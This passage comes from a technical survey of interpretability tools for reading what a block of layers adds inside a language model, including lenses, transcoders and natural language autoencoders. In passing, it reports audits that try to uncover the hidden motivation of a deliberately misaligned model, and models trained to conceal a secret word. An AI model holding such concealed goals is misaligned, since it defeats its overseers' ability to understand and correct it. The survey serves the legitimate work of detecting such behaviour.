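The tuned lens tends to return the eventual answer at every layer. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The J-lens matches the final prediction poorly, but Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect" because they want to expose intermediate steps, which is a reasonable position when the lens is used to read activations.

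The J-lens also did better in causal tests. On questions that combine several facts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's predictions about twice as much (measured by KL divergence) as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often.

*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) found a different result on older models when it tested how well each lens recovers the model's next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Refitting the lens for GPT-2 small on 150 texts instead of 30 did not help. Gurnee and colleagues also ranked the J-lens last on next-token prediction, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so these results contradict theirs less than they seem to. The J-lens also did worse at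 predicting tokens up to five positions later, which is harder to dismiss because the method averages over later positions.

The same post shows that scoring lenses by rank can be misleading. After the author set all but the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ to zero, the J-lens began to outperform the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers by predicting commas, spaces and other filler. Only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts.

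The outside review is more favourable. The reviewer and two students reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The reviewer finds the evidence for a "working memory" of intermediate concepts strong, especially where changing an intermediate step changes the answer. The reviewer considers the J-lens a crude approximation to this memory that will miss some concepts and show others that are not there, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. The review also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group. A net function is closer to an algorithm, so the J-lens can show what enters and leaves a block without showing how the block turns one into the other.

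All of these lenses are limited to single tokens, so an idea without a one-token name can appear only in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection" for "prompt injection". *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, includes an alternative that compares one Qwen model's activations with directions for more than 13,000 words and phrases, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand". However, a list of whole phrases still does not show how the concepts relate to one another.

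Most comparisons so far rely on tests by the lenses' own developers, and the R-lens tests closely follow Anthropic's. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) points to a separate benchmark, WorkspaceBench, which may make comparisons easier.

### A matrix between two middle layers

The J-lens covers only blocks that run to the end of the model, or nearly so. For a block that ends at a middle layer M, the corresponding matrix would be

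J_(N→M) = E[∂h_(M,t′) / ∂h_(N,t)].

Computing the matrix requires little change to the existing method. One traces the slopes back from layer M instead of from the end, and the code published with a set of lenses called *jacobian lens* already accepts a choice of target layer. Using the matrix in place of the block would take more work, for several reasons.

A surrogate has to predict h_M at a position from h_N at that position and all earlier ones. This calls for a separate matrix for each distance d, as in Elie's measurements, and a constant:

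h_(M,t) ≈ b + Σ_d J^(d) h_(N,t−d).

Even a separate fixed matrix for each distance between tokens would handle attention badly. In induction, a head copies from wherever the earlier match is, which may be 5 tokens back in one text and 50 in the next. The fixed matrices would copy a little from every distance. One could instead use the actual attention weights from each run, but then the surrogate would no longer explain how the block computes those weights.

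The prediction is also a stream vector, not a list of tokens, so converting it to words requires a second matrix, J_M, for the layers after the block. Both matrices are averages over texts, and their product does not generally equal J_N, the J-lens matrix for the block and the later layers together. Suppose the slope through the block is 1 on one text and 3 on another, while the slope through the later layers is 3 on the first text and 1 on the second. The slope through both is 3 on each text, so its average is 3, but the product of the separate averages is 2 × 2 = 4.

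Comparing the J-lens readouts before and after the block can be misleading, because J_N already includes the block's average effect. The difference between the readouts reflects only what the averaged matrix did not predict. Suppose a block doubles its input and the later layers change nothing, so that J_N = 2 and J_M = 1. If the input is 3, the block's output is 6, and the readout is 2 × 3 = 6 before the block and 1 × 6 = 6 after it. The readouts are identical although the block added 3. To see what the block added, one has to apply the later matrix to the net change, which gives J_M Δ = 1 × 3 = 3.

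The surrogate's FVE should refer to Δ, since even the identity matrix, which predicts that the block does nothing, could score well on h_M.

### Why a readable activation is weaker evidence

A J-lens readout is good if the right word ranks near the top, and very different matrices can meet this standard. In the two-token example, J_ℓ turned (1, 3) into (7, 3) and ranked A first. A matrix that produced (700, 3) or (4, −50) would also rank A first, but it would be useless for predicting the stream. Anthropic's tests are even more lenient, because they count a concept as found if it appears among the top tokens at any layer.

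A readout also gives more information about the vector than about the layers that J_ℓ replaces. If "Mars" appears in a readout halfway through the model, the first half has probably represented Mars. The second half might use that representation to find a colour or for something else, or it might not use it at all.

When a swap changes the answer, it rules out the last possibility. But the J-lens only supplies the directions to exchange, and the real later layers compute the new answer from the altered vector. A swap can therefore succeed even if J_ℓ h_ℓ predicts the final stream poorly.

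An imitation has to produce the right output for each input, so a wrong rule has more chances to fail. It still has to be tested on varied inputs, since the regression line for x² was perfect at −1 and 1 but badly wrong at 3. It also has to be compared with simple alternatives, because a constant can account for much of its success, as it did for the tuned lens in early layers.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how closely two lenses imitate the model's own predictions: the J-lens, which replaces the later layers with an averaged matrix, and the logit lens, which skips them. Through most of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens predictions were further from the model's than the logit lens predictions were. The averaged matrix was therefore usually a worse replacement for the later layers than no matrix, even at depths where its word lists were the most informative.

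## Can a sparse substitute show which features a block reads and writes?

A single matrix applies the same transformation to every input, which is largely why it is a poor substitute for many layers. A transcoder is more flexible because it activates different features for different inputs, and a researcher can list which features were active. Researchers first built transcoders for single MLPs and later extended them across layers.

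### How a transcoder works

The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues has two steps. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder turns these activations into a prediction of the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the vector the MLP reads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has one row of W_enc, the direction it reads, and one column of W_dec, the direction it writes. When x points far enough along the first direction, the feature adds the second to the output, scaled by its activation. Training minimizes

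|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards having few active features, and λ sets the balance.

The earlier example of a block that adds x² shows how a sparse substitute can improve on a matrix. Suppose one feature reads x, another reads −x, and both write +1. Together they add |x|, which is correct at −1 and 1, where the average slope predicted no change. At x = 3 they add 3 instead of 9, but a third feature, 3 · ReLU(x − 1), adds the missing 6 without changing the output at −1 or 1.

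The penalty term grows with the size of an activation, so it also makes features too weak. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that many newer designs use instead. TopK keeps the k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and leaves activations above it unchanged.

Because every feature reads and writes fixed directions, researchers can calculate how features connect. If feature i writes the direction d_i and feature j in a later layer reads e_j, i contributes z_i × (d_i · e_j) to the input of j at the same position. Only z_i, the activation of feature i, depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to see which tokens would activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish surnames.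 They got this list without looking at any text in which the feature was active.

### The skip transcoder

For a given set of k active features, a transcoder can only write combinations of k directions, while a real MLP may respond to small changes in its input along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a matrix that acts on every input:

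f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

They inserted this skip transcoder into several models and measured how much the loss rose. They compared it with a plain transcoder and with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output.

| Model | Active features | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
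| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, so some of these differences may be noise, but the skip transcoder had the lowest loss in every row. Its features were also at least as easy to describe as the plain transcoder's. But a list of active features leaves out whatever passes through W_skip, and Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of that matrix to future work.

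### The cross-layer transcoder

Training a separate transcoder for each layer often produces similar features in layer after layer. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′≤ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′,

where x^ℓ is the stream vector that the features of layer ℓ read and ŷ^ℓ is the prediction for the real MLP output y^ℓ. Training minimizes

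Σ_ℓ |ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ|² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · |W_dec,i^ℓ| · a_i^ℓ).

|W_dec,i^ℓ| is the length of all the feature's write vectors joined end to end. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

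A cross-layer transcoder imitates each layer's MLP output but leaves attention to the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues trace an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which on one prompt, they freeze the attention weights at their values from that prompt. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, when a model uses induction to complete "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the model copied the earlier "Sally" but not why it attended to that word.

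For a block from layer N+1 to layer M, one can add up everything each feature writes inside the block:

MLP part of Δ ≈ Σ_i a_i (d_i^(N+1) + … + d_i^M).

A cross-layer transcoder gives a sparse account of what the block's MLPs wrote, but that account is not a function of the block's input, so the transcoder is not a surrogate for the whole block. Some of its features belong to layers before the block and read the stream before it reaches h_N. Others are in the middle of the block and read the stream after the block's own attention steps have changed it.

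### The crosscoder

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, treat the cross-layer transcoder as a special case of the crosscoder, in which one set of sparse features reconstructs the vectors at several layers together. In a common form,

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ h_ℓ + b)

ĥ_ℓ = W_dec^ℓ f + b_ℓ.

If a researcher trains a crosscoder on just h_N and h_M, subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives

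Δ ≈ Σ_i f_i (d_i^M − d_i^N) + constant.

A feature with the same write vector at both layers passes through the block unchanged. A feature with write vectors d^N = (1, 0) and d^M = (1, 2) gains (0, 2) across the block. These differences could describe the net change compactly, but the encoder uses h_M, the block's output, to compute f, so a crosscoder of this form can't predict the block's output from its input.

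| Substitute | What it reads | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, with or without a skip matrix | Input of one MLP | Output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Input of every MLP | Output of every MLP, layer by layer |
| Crosscoder | The stream at several layers | The same stream vectors |
| Surrogate for a whole block | h_N at the current and earlier positions | h_M or Δ |

### Replacing many layers at once

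When researchers replace many MLPs together, each substitute receives input that the previous ones have distorted. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With all the MLPs replaced, the model's top next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

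Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how the damage grows in image models with 12 layers. These models divide an image into patches, keep a vector for each one, and use an additional summary token to classify the image. The results below are classification accuracies for a model called ViT-B/32, with 128 active features per token in each layer:

| Dataset | Original | Last 5 MLPs, per-layer | Last 5 MLPs, cross-layer | All 12 MLPs, per-layer | All 12 MLPs, cross-layer |
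|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.10% | 62.08% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 42.96% | 43.10% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.02% | 80.44% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

Either kind of transcoder could replace the last five MLPs with almost no loss. When all 12 were replaced, the cross-layer version did slightly worse than the per-layer version on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the cross-layer transcoder explained about 91% of the variance in the average MLP's output, but accuracy still fell by more than 10 points. The size of the drop depends on the model and the sparsity rule. In ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, a JumpReLU version lost only 1.2 points on ImageNet-100.

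When the researchers used the substitutes only at the summary token, accuracy stayed within half a point of the original, even with substitutes in all 12 layers. But the original MLPs were still processing the patches, and attention could bring their results to the summary token. A substitute that works at one position therefore may not work for the whole block.

Zhuo and colleagues tried to use the limited number of active features more efficiently in cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With ten active features in every layer, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then ranked the features of all layers together and kept the top 360 for each token.

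| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
| TopK, 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| TopK, 360 shared across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |

The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the predicted token that passes through features without passing through the part of the MLP outputs that the features failed to reconstruct. With the shared budget, layer 16 received 14.4 active features on average and the last layer received 0.9. The shared budget improved 27 layers and made the last nine slightly worse.

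The overall gain was small, and the middle layers remained the hardest to imitate, as they also were in the image models. This is inconvenient for block-level work, because the middle layers seem the most interchangeable and so the most natural to group together.

Making a transcoder larger improves it slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduces unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. The number of decoder matrices also grows quickly with depth, because each layer needs one for itself and one for every later layer. A 36-layer model needs 666 matrices.

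For smaller models, the compute required is manageable. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They report explained variance of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. They also tried to optimize the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Which features belong to the model?

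A sparse substitute could predict a block well with features that the model does not use. For single MLPs, one check is to compare the features with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features each correspond to a single neuron, and these "neuron features" tend to do well on this check. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features account for 57.9% of feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 82.8% at 27 billion. A neuron feature typically activates about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts.

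Features other than neuron features seldom reappear when a transcoder is retrained, even if the transcoder is much larger. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 of a transcoder's roughly 32,000 features had a close match in another training run, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. The neuron features also agreed much better with the MLP's Jacobian than the other features did.

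If features vary between training runs, a list of them partly reflects how training happened to divide up the computation. Comparing features with single neurons is less informative for a block of several layers, because a feature that summarizes several steps may not resemble any one neuron.

### Can features jump over intermediate steps?

The main objection to cross-layer transcoders is that their sparsity penalty favours replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines this in a toy model that computes a logical function in known steps. The transcoder can match the model's behaviour without showing how the model produced it.

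Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later layer turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder would use one feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder could instead produce both correct MLP outputs with a single feature that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas" to the first output and "Austin" to the second.

The shortcut also gets a smaller penalty. If every activation and every write vector has size 1, the two separate features have a total length of 2, while the single feature's two write vectors, concatenated, have a length of √2, or about 1.41. For n layers, the lengths are n and √n. Penalizing each layer's write vector separately would remove this advantage.

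If an experimenter replaced "Texas" with "California" between the two layers, the model would output "Sacramento", but the single feature would still write "Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their Copenhagen example. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show these interactions, so it is unfaithful if the original model works this way.

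Skipping steps can also raise the replacement score. In one pair of example graphs, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If features account for 80% of the influence at each step, they account for about 60% over 2.3 steps and 44% over 3.7. In another pair of example graphs, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate ones. A higher score may partly reflect shorter paths, whether or not the model's computation follows them.

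Consistent with this concern, Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder gives the first layers more features than one would expect from their low error, and gives the last layers very few. They attribute this to how little of the feature budget it takes to let early features write to later layers. However, the same pattern would appear if many early features did stay relevant throughout the model.

One reply is that the transcoder has to match the output of every layer, which leaves less room for a different method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) makes the comparison that two sorting algorithms required to have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. The reply works better for separate transcoders, whose later features must read the residual stream just before the MLP they imitate. In the Dallas example, the cross-layer shortcut matches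 both layers' outputs but still gets the model's steps wrong.

Even a transcoder for a single layer can use the wrong method. Olah trained one to imitate a model that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. One input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a feature that responded to this whole input and produced the whole output, a mechanism the original model didn't have, because training favors one active feature over three.

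Olah then added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

|J_MLP − J_transcoder|².

The memorized feature disappeared, although some of the others were still slightly distorted. In the Dallas example, such a penalty should also discourage the shortcut, because the shortcut, unlike the real second layer, doesn't respond to a nudge towards "Texas". The evidence comes from a toy model in a note that Olah calls very preliminary. Olah also expects a perfect match to be undesirable in real models, because superposition adds many small slopes that don't correspond to the active features.

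Shortcuts can also require more features. Suppose the later layer can supply a state's capital, governor or largest city, depending on the question. For 1,000 cities, a transcoder that skips the state needs 3,000 features, one for each combination of city and question. A transcoder that first identifies the state needs 1,150, with 1,000 to map cities to states and 150 for the combinations of 50 states and three questions. Limiting the number of features can therefore favour the real steps.

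Experiments on language models partly support cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues predicted how strongly features influence one another, then measured the actual effects by switching features off in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the simplified version behind their graphs. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This suggests the graphs are more trustworthy over a few layers than over many.

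If a block contains both layers, a surrogate that skips the intermediate step can still match the block's net function. The shortcut fails if h_N already contains "Texas" without "Dallas", for example because the text names the state directly. The real block would still supply the capital, but the surrogate would not. A good test of a block surrogate therefore includes inputs that already contain an intermediate result.

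### Training a substitute for the whole block

A sparse surrogate trained directly from h_N to h_M could take the form

Δ̂_t = b + W_skip h_(N,t) + Σ_i z_i(h_(N,1), …, h_(N,t)) d_i,

where t is the current position and d_i is the direction that feature i writes.

The activations z_i depend on every position up to t, but an ordinary encoder reads only one position, so it could at best learn the average effect of the missing context. Giving it the real attention weights would improve its predictions but leave those weights unexplained, as with a matrix.

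One layer of features would also have to summarize several nonlinear steps, which could require a separate feature for each combination of inputs. Training would compare only the final outputs of the surrogate and the block, so it would lose the constraint Olah describes, which comes from matching the model after every step. Jacobian matching could replace some of that constraint, but it would also have to cover the block's response to earlier positions.

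The very long vectors at the first token are another problem. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens whose activations at any layer were more than 20 times the batch average, and nearly all of these were first tokens. A block surrogate would probably need a similar filter, and its results would then not apply to the discarded tokens.

Paulo and colleagues suggest a simple step in this direction. Adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into what they call a "residual stream transcoder":

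x + f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + (W_skip + I)x + b₂.

This predicts the stream after the MLP instead of only what the MLP adds. If the transcoder reads a normalized copy of the stream, the identity has to act on the original vector. The suggestion concerns a single MLP, so it avoids the problems of attention and multiple steps.

Another approach keeps the cross-layer transcoder and asks which features produced a chosen part of the stream. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace influence towards a concept's direction θ inside the model instead of towards an output token. Their target is the score

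S = θ · h_ℓ.

For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the graph for the concept lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's top next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the graph for the next token lowered the score only to 101.8 but changed the top token every time.

The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the truthfulness features lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the score.

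To apply this to a block, a researcher could choose a direction in h_M and stop tracing at h_N. The graph would show which features carried influence from the block's input to that direction. It would cover only the chosen direction, and the attention weights would still be frozen.

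## Can tools that put activations into words describe a difference between two activations?

The methods so far produce lists of tokens, matrices or numbered features, which a researcher still has to interpret together. Newer tools use a language model to describe an internal vector in sentences. To learn about a block, a researcher could use such a tool to describe h_N and h_M separately and compare the two texts, or to describe their difference, Δ. Describing both activations may involve a layer the tool wasn't trained on. Describing Δ has a similar problem, because these tools are usually trained on activations rather than on differences between them.

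### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consists of an activation verbalizer and an activation reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation, rescaled to a suitable length. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, fewer than 500 tokens altogether. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the text, and a learned matrix and constant turn its last vector into an estimate of the original activation.

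At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

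Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer samples descriptions z of an activation h, and each one earns a reward based on

r = −|h − AR(z)|²,

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to that of the warm start. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict h from the sampled descriptions. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

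The researchers scale every activation to the same length before they compute the error, so only its direction affects the result. A description of Δ would therefore not show how large a change the block made, and the length of Δ has to be reported separately.

### What the descriptions get right and wrong

The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. Scores on all five improved during training, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

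The descriptions also helped in a more realistic test, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents without access to the training data that had caused the misalignment succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

Most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code developed by the verbalizer and reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

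False details are a more serious problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that were repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

More training can make the descriptions less informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tracked several tests over 500 training steps. After the first 100 steps, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction replaced details useful to a reader. Adding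 a reward for accuracy during a short final phase reduced false claims, but applying a similar reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

A common objection to all such tools is text inversion, meaning that the tool just recovers the text the model was reading and describes that. Researchers can test this with *Taboo* models, which are fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, so the word is not in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve such models, and the NLAs' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Text inversion cannot explain these cases, but it may still account for much of what the descriptions contain elsewhere.

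### Activation oracles answer questions

An activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers, whereas an NLA is trained without labels for what an activation contains. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as the tone it was supposed to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to produce the words just before or after the place where the activations came from.

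The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, followed by placeholder tokens and the question. Karvonen and colleagues add the activations to the oracle's own residual stream at the placeholders. They trained the oracle on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, whereas an NLA is normally trained on only one layer. They also designed the oracle to accept differences between activations, although they did not train it on any.

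Oracles can answer questions very different from those they were trained on. On the Taboo models, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. But it was often wrong, and it usually gave an answer even with little evidence, because it had not learned to express uncertainty.

The question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian could have guessed yes. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to about 10 percentage points.

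To explain a block, researchers could ask an activation oracle what the layers between h_N and h_M added. *Building better activation oracles* reports that oracles improve when they receive several layers at once, so supplying both vectors should be feasible. The difficulty is finding enough blocks for which researchers already know the correct answer.

### Adding and subtracting words

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on differences in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used published NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Their first experiment tested whether arithmetic on activations leads to corresponding changes in the descriptions.

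They built 30,176 word analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq". For each one they recorded the activations of the first three words, computed

h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) − h(Athens),

and had the NLA describe the result four times. At the word's own position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the target, here "Iraq", depending on the model. They named the third word (Baghdad) in 45–78% of cases and the second (Greece) in 27–34%, but almost never the word that had been subtracted.

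The NLA might have reached "Iraq" simply by associating it with Baghdad. To check, the researchers looked only at analogies in which descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target. Descriptions of the combined vector still named the target 77–82% of the time. Those that mentioned neither of the added words named it even more often, 91–95% of the time.

The result was less consistent at later positions. At the token that names the speaker's role, the descriptions named none of the four words. At the final line break before the reply, only the NLA for Llama still named the target reliably.

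These are strong results, but an analogy vector resembles an ordinary activation much more than Δ does. Suppose every activation has a first coordinate of 10, and the other two encode the place and whether the word is a country:

| Vector | Value |
|---|---|
| Athens | (10, 1, 0) |
| Greece | (10, 1, 4) |
| Baghdad | (10, 5, 0) |
| Greece + Baghdad − Athens | (10, 5, 4) |
| Greece − Athens | (0, 0, 4) |

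The analogy adds two activations and subtracts one, so the shared 10 remains and the result looks like a normal activation for Iraq. In a plain difference, the shared part cancels. Blasi Núñez and colleagues say that this is why such differences are probably unlike anything in the NLA's training data. Δ is also a plain difference, so the success with analogies doesn't show that an NLA can read it.

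### Differences between two models

The same study did test plain differences, but between two models at the same layer. The researchers gave an original model and a fine-tuned copy the same text and subtracted the original's activation from the copy's. They did this with 20 Taboo models for each of the four original models.

The descriptions named the secret word for most of the Taboo models, but success depended heavily on the position. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the difference is the same whatever the user writes. Within the message, the share of cases in which at least one of four descriptions named the word was usually below 30%. The results within the message are the better guide to how well descriptions would work for a block, because a block's Δ also varies with the text.

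The NLAs' descriptions included "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly all the Taboo models, even those with other secret words, so a few successes were weak evidence that the NLAs could detect the secret word. A description of Δ would likewise need to be compared with descriptions of unrelated differences.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested the tools on models fine-tuned on bad advice. An AI agent used each tool's output to guess what the fine-tuning had done, and received a grade from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens combines several older ways of reading a difference, including the logit lens. The last column is for an agent that could only ask the models questions.

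| Bad advice about | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA beat questioning alone but did worse than the other two methods on average. Its descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent then mistook the format for the main finding. This emphasis probably comes from training on ordinary activations, and it would be just as unhelpful for describing what a block added.

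Differences between models are also a favourable case for these tools. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect even in the first few tokens of random text. After such fine-tuning, one theme dominates the difference, whereas a block may do many things at once, and different things at each token.

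Both activations also come from the layer on which the NLA was trained, so they use roughly the same directions for the same concepts. Activations before and after a block may use different directions for the same concept. Suppose a concept has direction (1, 0) before the block and (0.6, 0.8) after it. If the block only carries the concept forward, Δ is (−0.4, 0.8). This has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the concept's direction after the block, so an NLA trained at the later layer might describe the block as having added the concept.

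Further training can make an NLA better at describing differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning on analogies and on differences from six Taboo models, with a bonus for naming the right word. On Taboo models left out of training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The bonus requires known answers, which are rarely available for a block. The reconstruction reward does not need them, and Hao trains a system on Δ itself.

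### Comparing two descriptions

The alternative is to describe the activations before and after a block separately and then compare the descriptions. In June 2026 the newsletter iter.ca reported an informal attempt at this with an NLA trained on layer 20. The NLA described activations from layers 18 and 22, and a language model then wrote about how the two descriptions differed. The results were poor and dealt mostly with spurious differences, which seemed to arise because each description happened to mention slightly different things.

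For example, suppose both activations contain the same 20 facts, and each description mentions any given fact with a probability of one half. On average, ten facts will then appear in only one of the two descriptions. If the block added one more fact, the second description would have a 50% chance of mentioning it. Even if it did, a reader would have to pick it out from about ten differences that the block didn't cause.

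If the omissions are random, sampling ten descriptions of each activation reduces the expected number of false leads to about 0.04. The newsletter's author probably sampled descriptions with the usual randomness, and suggests always choosing the most likely next token instead. That would make each description repeatable, but a small change in the activation could still change which facts the description mentions.

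Reconstruction error is another obstacle. A description with an FVE of 0.7 misses 30% of the variance. If the errors in two descriptions are independent, they add up to 60%, which could easily hide a block's change of only 10%. The errors at neighbouring layers are probably similar, though, and partly cancel. Describing Δ directly avoids this problem because the tool rescales the difference to full size before putting it into words.

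The verbalizer may also infer what the block computes. It is a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things the activation does not contain. Suppose h_N represents Dallas and a question about the state capital, and the block adds "Austin". The verbalizer might already infer "Austin" from h_N. Both descriptions would then include "Austin", and the comparison would miss what the block added.

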